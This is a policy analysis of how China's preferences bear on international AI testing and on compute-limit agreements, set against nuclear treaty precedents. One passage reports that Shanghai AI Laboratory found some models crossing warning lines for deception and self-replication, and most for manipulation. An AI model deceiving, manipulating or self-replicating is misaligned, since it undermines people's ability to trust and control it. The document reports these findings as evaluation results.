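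The national AI Safety Governance Framework covers severe risks more directly. The first version, from September 2024, listed the risks that AI could escape human control or help non-experts build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0, from September 2025, covers both and recommends grading risks by a system's use, its level of intelligence and the scale of its deployment. The framework is guidance for companies and regulators, and it does not specify what score on a cyber or biology test should stop a release.

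China's nearest equivalent to the British and American AI institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its international debut around the Paris summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. A foreign institute that wanted a partner to run tests would probably have to work with one of the association's members.

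The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it released a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not tolerate. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI systems.

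None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception, and most models crossed it for manipulation. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. These results are old by AI standards, and the finding on cyberattacks is probably the most outdated. But they show that a state-backed Chinese institution will publish unwelcome findings about Chinese models.

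Concordia AI's testing is broader but less detailed. In November 2025 it opened a platform that monitors risks related to cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, initially covering 50 models from 15 developers. The platform relies mainly on public benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat much of the work.

Neither organisation can stop a release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group told DigiChina in July 2026 that China's requirements for the underlying models were still modest compared with its rules on applications. In the same collection, Schaefer predicted more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. If Schaefer is right, China could set up the domestic testing that an agreement would require before countries have agreed on international terms.

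### Bessent's expectation and the Chinese accounts

In a speech on 10 November at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides had already agreed on the channel for serious incidents, but the exchange on testing was only expected.

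The broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网) wrote in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that the American side hoped to exchange "testing norms" (测试规范) for large models, but it reported no Chinese promise to do so. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called joint efforts by the two countries indispensable for better AI governance, according to *川普下周訪中促AI對話 貝森特讚美中破冰 預告年底第4度川習會*, a report in 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. Two days later, China Daily supported the dialogue in an editorial but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting technology exports.

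Testing does not appear in the official Chinese texts, either in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the September agreement, or in Xinhua's account of the meeting between Xi and Trump in Shenzhen. But the two governments agreed to exchange views on risks, which could include testing. Beijing may not want to announce a subject before there is a result.

The people in charge are another reason for caution. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's summary of the September talks listed AI seventh of ten items, after coal, farm goods and financial services. Trade officials can authorise an exchange on testing, but they would need specialists to carry it out, and neither side has publicly named any. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported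 that the next session would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December.

### The network of AI institutes

Britain, the United States and several of their partners already test models together. Belfield's September 2024 list of members of the planned network of AI safety institutes does not include China, although he notes that the Communist Party had promised to set up an institute. The network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China does not seem to have joined since. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

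The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in 2024, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see whether separate teams would get comparable results. Later exercises covered other languages and then, in July 2025, AI agents, which were tested partly on hacking tasks.

The members were more interested in whether their methods agreed than in which model did best. Agreement on methods matters for a treaty because a model's score can depend on how many attempts it gets, what tools it has and how skilfully the testers prompt it. Two honest institutes could therefore disagree about whether the same model had failed. The network's members have begun to find and reduce such differences, but no Chinese institute is involved.

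Beijing could fairly call the network a small circle, though Kenya's membership makes it harder to describe as a club of rich countries. When a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries on 16 November, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian. China would probably object in the same way if the network wrote a testing standard and then presented it for signature. It might respond differently if invited to help draft the standard, since it signed the Bletchley declaration when Britain invited it.

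### One rule in three venues

Suppose governments adopt a rule that developers must have their strongest models tested for cyberattack capability before release and share the results. A Beijing company then finishes an open-weight model, and testers find that it can break into a bank's network without human help.

| Venue | Whom the rule binds | Who sees sensitive results | Who judges a failure |
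|---|---|---|---|
| UN body | States that ratify a treaty, at present probably without the United States | The body's technical staff, with summaries for all members | A board of member states |
| WAICO | Members that accept the rule, of which only China has developers near the frontier | Whoever the members choose, possibly including Russia and Iran | The Council, or Chinese testers on its behalf |
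| US-China channel | The two governments, and their companies through national law | Officials of both governments | Each government for its own companies |

A UN body would probably resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors report to a board of 35 states. The board can vote that a state has broken its obligations and refer the case to the Security Council. If an AI body worked the same way, China could lose a vote on a Beijing company's model and still veto any penalty in the Security Council.

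China has accepted parts of such a system before. In February 2006 it voted with the majority on the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Security Council, although that meant judging another state. It has also let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons into its chemical plants since the 1990s. China's respect for sovereignty therefore doesn't rule out foreign checks, at least where most major powers accept the same ones.

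The bigger problem with the UN version is that the United States would be absent. The Beijing company would have to hold back its model while an American competitor could release one just as dangerous. China has little reason to accept a strict test in its preferred venue as long as Washington refuses to take part.

In WAICO, the rule would restrict Chinese companies more than any others, unless members also applied it to the models they buy. If Brazil and Indonesia refused to let their banks and ministries use untested models, American developers who wanted those customers would have to have their models tested too. WAICO's reported functions do not include testing, but Xinhua's text of China's 2025 action plan encourages "mutual recognition platforms for security assessment" as part of the help for developing countries. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results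 without repeating the tests.

Mutual recognition would be useful to a government like Zambia's, which is unlikely to have specialists who can test a frontier model. But Chinese testers would then be judging mostly Chinese companies on everyone else's behalf. Beijing also might not want to share full cyber results, since they could show Iran or Myanmar how to get a Chinese model to attack a bank, and it could end up giving most members only a certificate.

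A US-China agreement would cover nearly all the leading developers and keep the sensitive details among fewer people, but those people work for the two governments with the most reason to fear each other's hackers. The Straits Times reported that Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" on 20 November and said attackers were already using them. American agencies have been examining AI models for months and share what they learn about cybersecurity through a Treasury project called Gold Eagle, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Someone would have to decide how many of those findings Beijing could see.

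The two governments would also have no neutral body to settle disputes. If American testers judged the Beijing company's model too dangerous and Chinese testers disagreed, officials could argue about it, and Washington could threaten trade measures. Public statements do not specify who would staff even the simpler incident channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

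Chinese law complicates all three versions. Under a 2021 regulation, makers of network products must report security flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not disclose unpublished flaws to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If a test uncovered a new flaw in banking software, the Chinese testers could warn the maker but not the UN, WAICO's other members or the US government. China would need to create an exemption or share results only after the maker had fixed the flaw. The US government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use, so it might well prefer delayed sharing too.

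### How much the venue matters

Some people think the venue matters little for testing because researchers can share methods without a treaty, and there is good evidence for this. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free to download in Shanghai as well as London. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI publish their methods in English. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, agreed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. American officials have repeatedly tested Chinese open-weight models without needing permission.

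But most of that testing came after release, when it was too late to withhold the model. Informal exchange also works best for methods that are safe to publish. Good tests often aren't, because developers can train on public questions and criminals can use a guide to getting the most dangerous behaviour out of a model. Sharing a method also doesn't oblige any company to use it.

The opposing view is that sovereignty and secrecy make the venue decisive. Relations in 2026 give it some support, because they are too poor for the two governments to hand each other unreleased models. In September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (units of text) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. After the Washington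 summit, Trump said he did not want to "integrate" AI development with China and wanted to keep the American lead, the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported in *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*.

But they would not hand them to a UN laboratory either, so secrecy supports national testing as much as it supports any particular venue. If each country tested its own companies' models by an agreed method and shared only summaries and urgent warnings, the choice of venue would affect fewer decisions. The venue would still determine which countries received the summaries and what happened when one government doubted another's result.

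China's preference for the UN seems compatible with an agreement on testing methods, which China and the United States could work out first and offer to all other countries later. It would be a more serious obstacle to a rule with penalties, because China wants all countries to take part in decisions and the United States refuses to let an international body judge its companies.

The two governments could try a small joint test without settling these questions first. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each run the same public hacking tests on an existing open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, and then compare their scores and settings. They would learn whether they measure the same thing, and neither would have to reveal a secret. If Beijing declined because the test was outside the UN, that would show that the venue matters more than the record so far suggests.

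## How China's preferences would affect limits on training and compute

Chinese officials don't seem to have proposed a limit on training, and they have not publicly ruled one out. But they have said a lot about chips, sovereignty and who is entitled to develop AI, and those views bear on almost every part of such a limit.

### What an inspector would have to count

The core of a limit is a threshold, a number of operations above which developers may not train a model, or may do so only with permission. Governments and companies would declare their chips, data centres and planned training runs. Inspectors would check that the declarations were true and complete.

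The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A Biden administration export rule of January 2025 required a licence to send abroad the parameters of closed models trained with more than that, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Belfield notes that a draft Chinese AI law also used training compute to pick out models for extra scrutiny.

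A developer with 30,000 chips roughly as fast as Nvidia's H100 would need about 96 days to do 10²⁶ operations. This assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses 40% of this capacity, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

| Assumption changed | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
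| None (30,000 chips at 40% use) | 96 days |
| 30% use | 129 days |
| 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed | 48 days |
| 300,000 chips | Under 10 days |
| 760 chips | Over 10 years |

To check a limit on training compute, an inspector would have to establish how many chips the developer used to train a model, of what type, how intensively and for how long. A treaty would also have to define an operation, because the same chip performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The inspector would also have to work out which jobs belonged to the same model, since a developer could train a model for 48 days in one data centre, then copy it to another and continue there.

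In Belfield's account, companies would first notify their government of large training runs. Auditors would later receive anonymised reports on how the biggest data centres used their chips, and could send cryptographic puzzles to chips at random. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but it may also be processing customers' queries, so a late reply would justify further investigation without proving a violation. The auditor would learn only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets. Regulators might eventually visit data centres to check the chips for tampering.

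Counting chips would not be enough, because Chinese and American companies already have access to far more than a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s suitable for frontier work. If all of these could work on one model, they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. Inspectors would therefore have to see what the chips were doing, which would require either continuous monitoring or a cap on how many chips may work together.

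They would also have to look beyond China and the United States. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said, citing the White House, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. An inspector who visited only data centres in China would have missed that training run. Nvidia's sales records also don't cover Chinese-made chips. Belfield thinks governments could track advanced chips because many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. As Chinese manufacturers expand, an agreement would increasingly need Beijing to open their production records too.

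A ceiling would also need regular revision. Belfield cites an estimate that developers could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, and better methods let them get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed ceiling would not stop capability from growing. Whoever could change the ceiling would have lasting power over the developers. Beijing's demand that all countries take part in decisions would then apply to votes on revisions long after the agreement was signed.

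### Beijing's answers to the calls for a slowdown

Guo Jiakun made no commitment on the pace of AI development in his statement of 15 September 2026, his second on the subject in two days. Three days earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had advanced extremely fast since about the summer and that work to prevent risks needed time to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed.

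In his first and sharper reply, Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served no one's interest, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao gives the Chinese term for "fear-mongering" as 威胁叙事, "threat narratives". That term could equally refer to claims that China is the danger, although the English sounds like a dismissal of the dangers of AI.

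Amodei had given him grounds for the second complaint. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Amodei's essay described a Chinese victory in the AI race as a serious danger to the world. He called for a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against smuggling, rented computing power and distillation. He thought these measures could greatly widen the American lead within three to five years. He also wanted the two countries to discuss safety.

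On 15 September, Guo said that AI's incredible speed made it all the more important to regulate the technology and strengthen safeguards promptly, according to Xinhua. He pointed to version 3.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had published the day before with an updated classification of risks. So he accepted that fast progress increases the risk, but his remedy was to work faster on safeguards.

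State media were more hostile, and Global Times called the slowdown a "Cold War script". The Insider, a Russian news site, summarises a Washington Post report that also quotes a magazine article by China's minister of state security. In it, he complained that some countries use the language of national security to keep advanced technology from others. The Post treated this as part of the reaction, but the quoted passage does not mention slowing down. The minister probably wrote the article before Amodei's essay appeared, since the magazine came out the same weekend. The article is better evidence of his views on chip controls.

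Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lianhe Zaobao that Amodei's measures could have legitimate grounds in security and intellectual property, but would easily turn into competition policy if they were judged by whether they delayed Chinese AI. He thinks China and the United States disagree about how safety relates to development and about who defines the rules. He suggests starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants. A ceiling on training would be too broad for that starting point, although inspectors could in principle verify it.

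### Who should have computing power

Chinese officials talk more about spreading computing power than about restricting it. In October 2024, China's delegation told the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that developing countries wanted to develop AI on equal terms and use it peacefully (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*, 2024). It listed AI infrastructure first among the fields in a Chinese plan for cooperation with them. "Peaceful use" is also a term in nuclear treaties, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons kept their right to civilian reactors.

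Chinese officials have made the same point more broadly. In June 2026 the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026). A month later in Shanghai, Xi warned against a "new historical injustice in AI" and against placing one country's security above that of others, according to the ministry's account.

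China's practical offers have been more modest. Xi's five-year pledges in Shanghai included an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries but no stated quantity of computing power, which China itself is short of, so sharing compute is mostly a principle so far. The principle would still constrain Beijing in a negotiation, because a ceiling that left poorer countries with no way to get compute would be hard to defend to the governments whose support China wants. Sharing could also make a limit harder to check, because each new country with a large data centre would need to be inspected.

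### The American rule on rented chips

The United States already limits China's computing power without a treaty. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote a rule against such rentals, which BIS (2026) announced in mid-November. It took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen.

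Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Linked data centres count as one, a definition a treaty could borrow. Those already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American buyers there.

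The set amount is small, equal to about 760 H100s according to ChinaTalk, or about 330 newer Nvidia chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A developer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers far more than frontier training. It exempts computing power that only runs commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users.

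The rule could have a large effect. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of all Chinese computing power and a third of the computing power suitable for frontier training. By the end of 2028, each tenth of this rented power that the rule stops would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given level of frontier compute by a little over a month. The effect depends heavily on enforcement, because officials could interpret the exemption generously and intermediaries could keep hiding their Chinese customers.

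Guo responded that Washington was overstretching national security and breaking understandings between the two countries. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Officials had used much the same language in January 2025, when Guo accused Washington of abusing export controls "to maliciously suppress China", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025).

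Beijing has several reasons to see such controls as exclusion. One government sets them alone, and affected countries have no vote and no neutral body to appeal to. The controls apply to a company because of where it is headquartered, regardless of what it wants to compute. They also apply to third countries. Five now need licences, and three of those, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, have signed the agreement to found WAICO, which gives Chinese diplomats a receptive audience for the complaint. Above all, a Chinese company cannot regain access by behaving safely, as it could under a rule that set the same conditions for everyone.

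The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the controls by saying it wants to stop others from using sensitive technology to threaten national security. It says the new rule only treats rented chips the same as shipped ones. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule closes dangerous loopholes that China had exploited for years. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap in AI.

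There is also a safety argument for chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes the view, held by Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls, that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down at the same time. On this view, chip controls make an American slowdown possible. The argument is coherent, but no Chinese government is likely to see a measure that keeps China behind as a contribution to common safety.

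The American texts make it hard to deny that the controls have a competitive aim. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, and cited the need to maintain "technological superiority". The security concerns can also be real, since an army or a hacking group can use a model that needs far less compute than a frontier training run. But an official who wanted to offer China a safety agreement would have to explain which controls would end once China complied, and the November rule includes no such condition.

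### Three proposals and Beijing's principles

Published proposals for limits differ in how they treat countries without frontier developers and in whether they leave the chip controls in place. A rough test, based on Beijing's stated principles, is whether a proposal treats states as equals, lets every state join and gives all of them a fair chance to use the technology.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the strictest proposal. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and stops dangerous research, while leaving people the AI applications they already have. Because the parties don't trust each other, inspectors would track the chips. China would lead as Washington's equal, but Zambia or Brazil could fairly call the plan co-governance by major powers, which Wang Yi has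 rejected. The coalition could admit other states to meet this objection. The research ban would be harder for Beijing to accept, because inspectors would have to check what Chinese scientists were working on as well as what their computers were doing.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, that would promote research and share benefits as well as monitor safeguards. An agency that offers help along with inspections is close to what Chinese diplomats ask of the UN, so this part of the proposal would probably suit Beijing best. But Belfield thinks the agency could grow out of cooperation among the AI institutes of the United States and its partners. China is not part of that cooperation, and Chinese officials would want a different starting point.

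He would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states with certified regulation could import advanced chips. This would be fairer than the current controls in one respect, because a state could earn access by complying. But it would still build on American export controls, and chip-making countries would have much less to fear from it than chip-buying ones.

The incentive may also be weaker than Belfield expected in 2024. The Straits Times reports that Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the best chip it can buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. China already declines some American chips, so it will not accept inspectors just to be allowed more of them. It might accept inspectors in exchange for the newest chips or chipmaking equipment, but Washington is much less willing to offer those.

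Belfield's last proposal would fail all three tests. Under it, the United States and its allies would run a frontier project, and agreements with adversaries would be the final phase.

Amodei's plan does little better on these points, but its subject matter is more promising. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, and companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. China would join only at the third step, in which democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate to limit military uses of AI in biology and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026).

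| Proposal | Equal standing of states | Open to all | Fair access to the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence agreement | Equal for China and the US, less so for others | Possible, if the coalition admits them | Existing applications stay available |
| International AI Agency | Yes, if all members help to govern it | Yes, though it might start among US partners | Benefit-sharing is part of its task |
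| Secure Chips Agreement | Importers bear most of the risk | Yes, on certification | Chips only for states that comply |
| Amodei's three steps | No, it sorts states by political system | Only at the last step | Strict chip controls on China remain |

For the last step, Amodei chose two risks that neither government should want, which is roughly what Sun recommends. Self-improvement would be very hard to check, though, because much of the compute in that work goes into running AI systems that write code and design experiments, and a threshold for training runs would not count that compute.

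### The nuclear test ban

The closest precedent for China's behaviour in talks on a technical limit is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it between 1994 and 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus. China took part throughout and kept testing nuclear weapons until July 1996.

On-site inspections were one of the last disputes in the negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. China wanted each inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 34 members, while the United States preferred a lower threshold. In August 1996 the two governments settled on 30 votes, four more than a simple majority. China also objected to letting governments use the results of spying to justify an inspection request. It feared, with some reason,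 that a rival would use inspections to look at military sites unrelated to testing.

India then blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three in September 1996. China signed the treaty on 24 September, the first day it could, but has not ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either, and its Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

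China's record on the nuclear test ban is encouraging in some ways. It accepted the same rule as the United States, although it had carried out only 45 tests and the United States had learned far more from over 1,000. It agreed to inspections by a body in which it would have one vote and no veto, and it announced a moratorium on the day of its last test. But China signed the treaty only after completing the tests it thought it needed. It has also avoided inspections by not ratifying the treaty, since they can begin only once the treaty is in force.

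The bar for approving inspections would matter even more for AI than for nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the earth and can release radioactive gas, so monitoring stations in other countries can detect it. A data centre's heat and electricity use are also visible from outside, but they look much the same whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, so inspectors would have to go in more often and on weaker evidence. A council that needed 30 of 51 votes each time might rarely send them. Routine visits that require no vote, like those of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, would work better, and China already accepts such visits to its chemical plants.

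The speed of inspections is a smaller problem than one might expect. Under the test ban treaty, the council would have 96 hours to decide on a request, and inspectors would have to reach the country within six days of the request. On that schedule, they would arrive well before a 96-day training run ended, but the same run on 300,000 chips could finish about four days after they landed.

### The non-proliferation treaty

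China's history with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide to how it responds to unequal rules. The treaty lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, and forbids all others to acquire any. China qualified, having tested its first bomb in 1964, but it refused to join and denounced the treaty as a device by which the two superpowers protected their monopoly. Beijing had no vote when the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in 1968, because the government in Taipei still held China's seat.

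China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992. The text was unchanged and as unequal as before, but China's circumstances were different. It had an established arsenal and was trying to end the isolation that followed the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France, the only other recognized nuclear power still outside the treaty, had also announced that it would join.

China can come to accept rules it did not write, even rules it has called unjust. But in this case it took 24 years to do so, and the unequal treaty it joined was in its favor. This offers little hope that China would accept a ceiling on training that left it at a disadvantage.

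A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations on training could lock in an American lead. xAI has already trained a model above it, and if the agreement let developers keep their existing models, American companies would own systems that Chinese companies were barred from building. This would resemble the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with China in the position of the countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. If American companies had to withdraw their models above the ceiling, the limit would apply equally to both countries, but it would erase a lead that the US government openly wants to keep.

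Even a ceiling on training runs that applied equally to everyone would leave other inequalities, because it would not restrict how many runs a company carries out or how many copies of a finished model it uses. By Rhodium Group's figures, the computing power installed in the United States in 2027 will be about six or seven times what Chinese companies can use, or 12 times if Washington strictly enforces its controls. Beijing could respond by seeking a limit on total computing power. Washington would then have to leave chips idle or accept China's right to many more, and American negotiators would find either hard to accept.

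### Venue against capability and trust

The record on nuclear treaties gives good reason to think that the venue is secondary. The test ban went through the process that Chinese officials recommend, with long talks in a multilateral body and an overwhelming vote at the UN. China and the United States both signed it, but neither has ratified it. China joined the non-proliferation treaty when its interests changed, although the venue and the text were the same as before. Dozens of governments had seats at the test ban talks in Geneva, but the hardest question about inspections went to Chinese and American negotiators.

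Expectations about the future balance of computing power may matter more than any principle. Rhodium Group estimates that under strict controls the American advantage in computing power could be 17-fold in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but fivefold if it grows fast. A Chinese leader who expected the 17-fold gap would have a strong reason to want a ceiling soon, while one who expected the fivefold gap might prefer to wait. American leaders have the opposite incentives, so the two governments may never want a limit at the same time unless both come to fear the technology itself.

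But the venue would still affect who is in the agreement. The test ban treaty can't take effect until 44 listed states ratify it. Negotiators chose the states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the Geneva conference in 1996, and that choice has kept the treaty out of force ever since. For AI, the countries that host data centres would matter almost as much as the developers. ChinaTalk finds that three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A ceiling that covered only China and the United States would therefore need Malaysia's help from the start. That help would be much easier to get if Malaysia had taken part in the talks, so on this point Beijing has a practical argument for wide participation as well as a principled one.

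The venue would also affect inspections. Under a bilateral agreement, each visit would depend on consent that either government could withdraw during a trade dispute. Routine visits by a standing agency would be steadier, and Chinese officials could tell their public that inspectors from many countries were applying one rule to everyone. They would probably also ask for a high bar before any special inspection, as they did in 1996, whereas under a bilateral agreement they could simply refuse one.

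China's preferences would change the text of an agreement most on compensation. A US-China agreement could consist of a limit and checks on compliance, perhaps with some relief from chip controls. An agreement in the universal body China prefers would also have to offer something to the roughly 190 countries that have no frontier developer, since they would be giving up the option of building frontier AI, even if they cannot yet afford to. As in the nuclear bargain, they would ask for help with peaceful uses, in this case computing power for hospitals, weather forecasting and research. China has supported that demand in principle for years. The donors would have to supply the chips, and for now the best ones come from companies that need Washington's permission to export them.
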